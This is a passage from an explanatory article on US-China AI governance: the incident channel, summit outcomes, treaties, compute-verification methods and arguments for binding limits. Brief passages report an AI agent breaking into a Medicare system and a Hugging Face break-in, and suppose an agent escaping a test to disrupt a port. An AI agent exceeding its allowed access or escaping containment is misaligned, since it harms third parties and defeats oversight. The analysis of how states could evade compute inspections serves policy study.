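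This arrangement brings AI to senior officials who already meet regularly. It also places AI alongside tariffs and chips, and disagreement over chips had already hindered the talks in Geneva. Sun told the news agency AFP in May that keeping chip exports in separate meetings could improve the atmosphere, TAG24 reported.

The incident channel is the most concrete result so far. The White House said in a fact sheet that the two countries had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave nearly the same account in *Urgent* (2026).

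By 17 November neither the US nor China had said who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments took five months to write a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that does specify some of these details. It covers accidents that could spread significant radiation to another country, and lists what a government must report, such as the time, place and likely cause.

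A government can warn another about an AI incident only if it knows about the incident itself. OpenAI took four weeks after finding the Medicare breach in its records to email Australia, an American ally. If the agent had broken into a Chinese health agency instead, the White House could have warned Beijing only if OpenAI had told it first. California's reporting law would probably not have applied, so the usefulness of the channel between the two governments depends partly on stronger domestic reporting rules.

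### What happened in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

When Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks, according to a Xinhua report in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In Washington the next day, Trump said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

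Bessent gave a more specific account the same day, but his wording varied. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that picks its own target would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, so there is no text to show which version Xi accepted.

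It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Neither government had announced a separate date by 17 November or publicly reported a separate session by 5 December. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the "next exchange" probably meant the presidents' meeting. If so, the November round took place, but two presidents with trade, Taiwan and Iran to discuss can't do the work of technical experts. They are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

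### Summits, a treaty and the United Nations

The international AI summits have done more to define the danger than to limit it. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU promised to work on shared thresholds for severe risk before the next summit. These thresholds could have provided the definition that an agreement needs. But China didn't sign the Seoul pledge, and the Paris summit in February 2025 ended without shared thresholds.

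At the Paris summit, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, while China accepted it. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, but its commitments were voluntary. None of the summits appointed inspectors or set penalties for governments. The companies' promises in Seoul and the Paris Call of November 2026 also lacked any means of enforcement.

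The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, has written the first binding international treaty on AI. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it on the day it opened for signature in September 2024, but China has not signed. A country that signs is not bound by the treaty until it also ratifies it.

The treaty requires members to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It leaves out national defence, lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly excludes research on systems not yet in use. It therefore largely does not cover military competition or the internal testing where the worst incidents of 2026 happened. Members report to one another on how they apply the treaty, but they face no fines. It may still help people whom automated systems treat unfairly, which is closer to its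 purpose.

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel summarises evidence on non-military AI without recommending particular policies. It can give countries a common account of an incident, as it did after the Hugging Face break-in, but it has no power to enter laboratories. The dialogue lets small countries question large ones, but it has no power over any of them.

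China's foreign ministry said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) that China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. The United States opposes this. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the 40 members of a UN panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

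On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Independent oversight would provide a way to detect violations, which the other international efforts lack. But Guterres can't make any country accept it, and his term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

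### What inspectors could see

Suppose two countries agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and one of them tries to do it anyway. An AI chip of the H100 type, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, can manage roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and in training might achieve 40% of that. The run would need

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 32,000 chips working for 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts for each chip, including cooling, they would draw 45 megawatts, as much as more than 35,000 American homes. A site that size is hard to hide from satellites. But a patient cheat could spread the work over a year, using 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts, and put them in an ordinary data centre.

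| What inspectors could check | What they could learn | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | How much computing power a country could have | Smuggled chips, and how buyers use legal ones |
| Data centres, from space or in person | Where large sites are | Work spread across many ordinary sites |
| Power use | Whether many chips are running hard | Whether the chips are training a model or answering customers |
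| Records stored by the chips | Whether a training run broke the limit | Unregistered chips, or tampering |
| Tests of finished models | Some dangerous abilities | Undisclosed models, and abilities the testers fail to find |

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training and that developers keep a record of each run. Inspectors could then take a sample of chips and repeat small parts of the training to check whether the record was true.

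A sample can be surprisingly small. If a country had a million registered chips and used 8,000 of them for a secret run, inspectors who checked 500 at random would find at least one of the 8,000 with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.008)⁵⁰⁰ = 98%.

This works only if the 8,000 chips are on the register. Smuggled chips would never appear in the sample, so inspectors would also have to track chips from the factory onward. That is feasible for new chips but much harder for those already sold.

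Some important things leave almost nothing to observe. At two bytes each, the weights of the 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier example take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A few researchers can know a better training method without writing it down. Better methods also weaken the limit on computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a legal training run of 10²⁶ operations would achieve what once took 8 × 10²⁶.

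Arms control offers a precedent for limiting only what others can see. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme despite it.

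### The case for small agreements

Many specialists want governments to begin with incidents and misuse. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, another expert in Concordia AI's summary, calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and suggests joint exercises, a way to communicate about incidents, and exchanges on how to evaluate models. Each country would gain from these measures even if the other kept racing, so the measures need hardly any enforcement.

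In a crisis, a warning could keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an AI agent escaped from a test in California and shut down part of Shanghai's port, Chinese officials would have to decide within hours whether the United States had attacked them. An American official who called first, explained the accident and sent the agent's records could prevent retaliation. But a government that really had attacked the port might make the same call, so Chinese engineers would have to be able to check the records.

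Calls between governments also help only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Cooperation against misuse soon leads to disagreement over open-source models. Bessent has mentioned protocols for uncontrollable agents and for keeping cyber and biological weapons capabilities from non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The surest way to keep a dangerous model from criminals is to keep its weights private, but China's leading developers publish theirs. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, also quoted by Concordia AI, supports exchanges on incidents and testing but warns against using security to justify restrictions on open-source models.

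Sharing tests is also sensitive. A good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen contains dangerous knowledge, and the United States classifies its main tests of hacking ability. It would be better to start by sharing methods for isolating an agent during a test, because these reveal few secrets and each country is safer if the other's agents stay contained.

A more basic objection is that small agreements can take the place of larger ones. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, says the year's three summits served China's aim to "keep dragging things out and keep talking" (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026)). An American government that doesn't want rules can use talks in the same way. The incident channel is still worth having, but it leaves both countries as free to race as before.

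### The case for binding limits

People who want binding limits argue that if rushed development is the main danger, a warning system does not address it, because it only deals with accidents after they happen. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, called for governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines for AI by the end of 2026. With less than a month left before that deadline, governments had not agreed on any.

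The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published a detailed draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of what the 500-billion-parameter model took, and require monitoring of large groups of AI chips. Such a low limit would leave more room for error, because a cheat would have to exceed it many times over to reach the frontier. But it would also stop a great deal of useful work, and countries outside the treaty might have to be forced to comply. A government that doubts the danger would not accept these drawbacks.

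A limit on training compute set closer to today's frontier would block less AI development, but inspectors would have a harder time enforcing it. It would also have to fall as training methods improved, or be tied to what models can do. Capability tests track the danger more closely than compute does, but a country could withhold its most capable model from the testers.

For now, the main obstacle to an agreement is that the United States thinks it is winning. At the White House summit in September, Xi said the two countries had the responsibility to keep AI under human control, while Trump posted that he wanted to keep it "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026). Two days later, Trump said America would not be "putting on brakes". He put America's lead at a year or more and accused China of wanting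 to stop American progress, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Trump has a point, because a country that is behind gains from slowing the leader down, which gives the leader reason to suspect its motives. This is a strong argument against an American pause that China doesn't match. It is weaker against a limit that both countries observe and can check, because such a limit would preserve the American lead. China would then have more reason to refuse than the United States, and might ask for something in return, such as access to advanced chips. The United States couldn't take back chips it had already supplied if China later broke the agreement.

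Waiting would hurt the United States too, because it can ask for more while it is ahead than it could after China caught up. Other estimates put its lead at months or close to nothing. American officials would need to decide what they want from a limit before that lead disappears.

Even a willing president would need two-thirds of voting senators to approve a formal treaty, or 67 if all 100 vote. The president can make a smaller agreement alone, as Trump did with the incident channel, but the next president could abandon it as quickly as Trump abandoned Biden's reporting rule.
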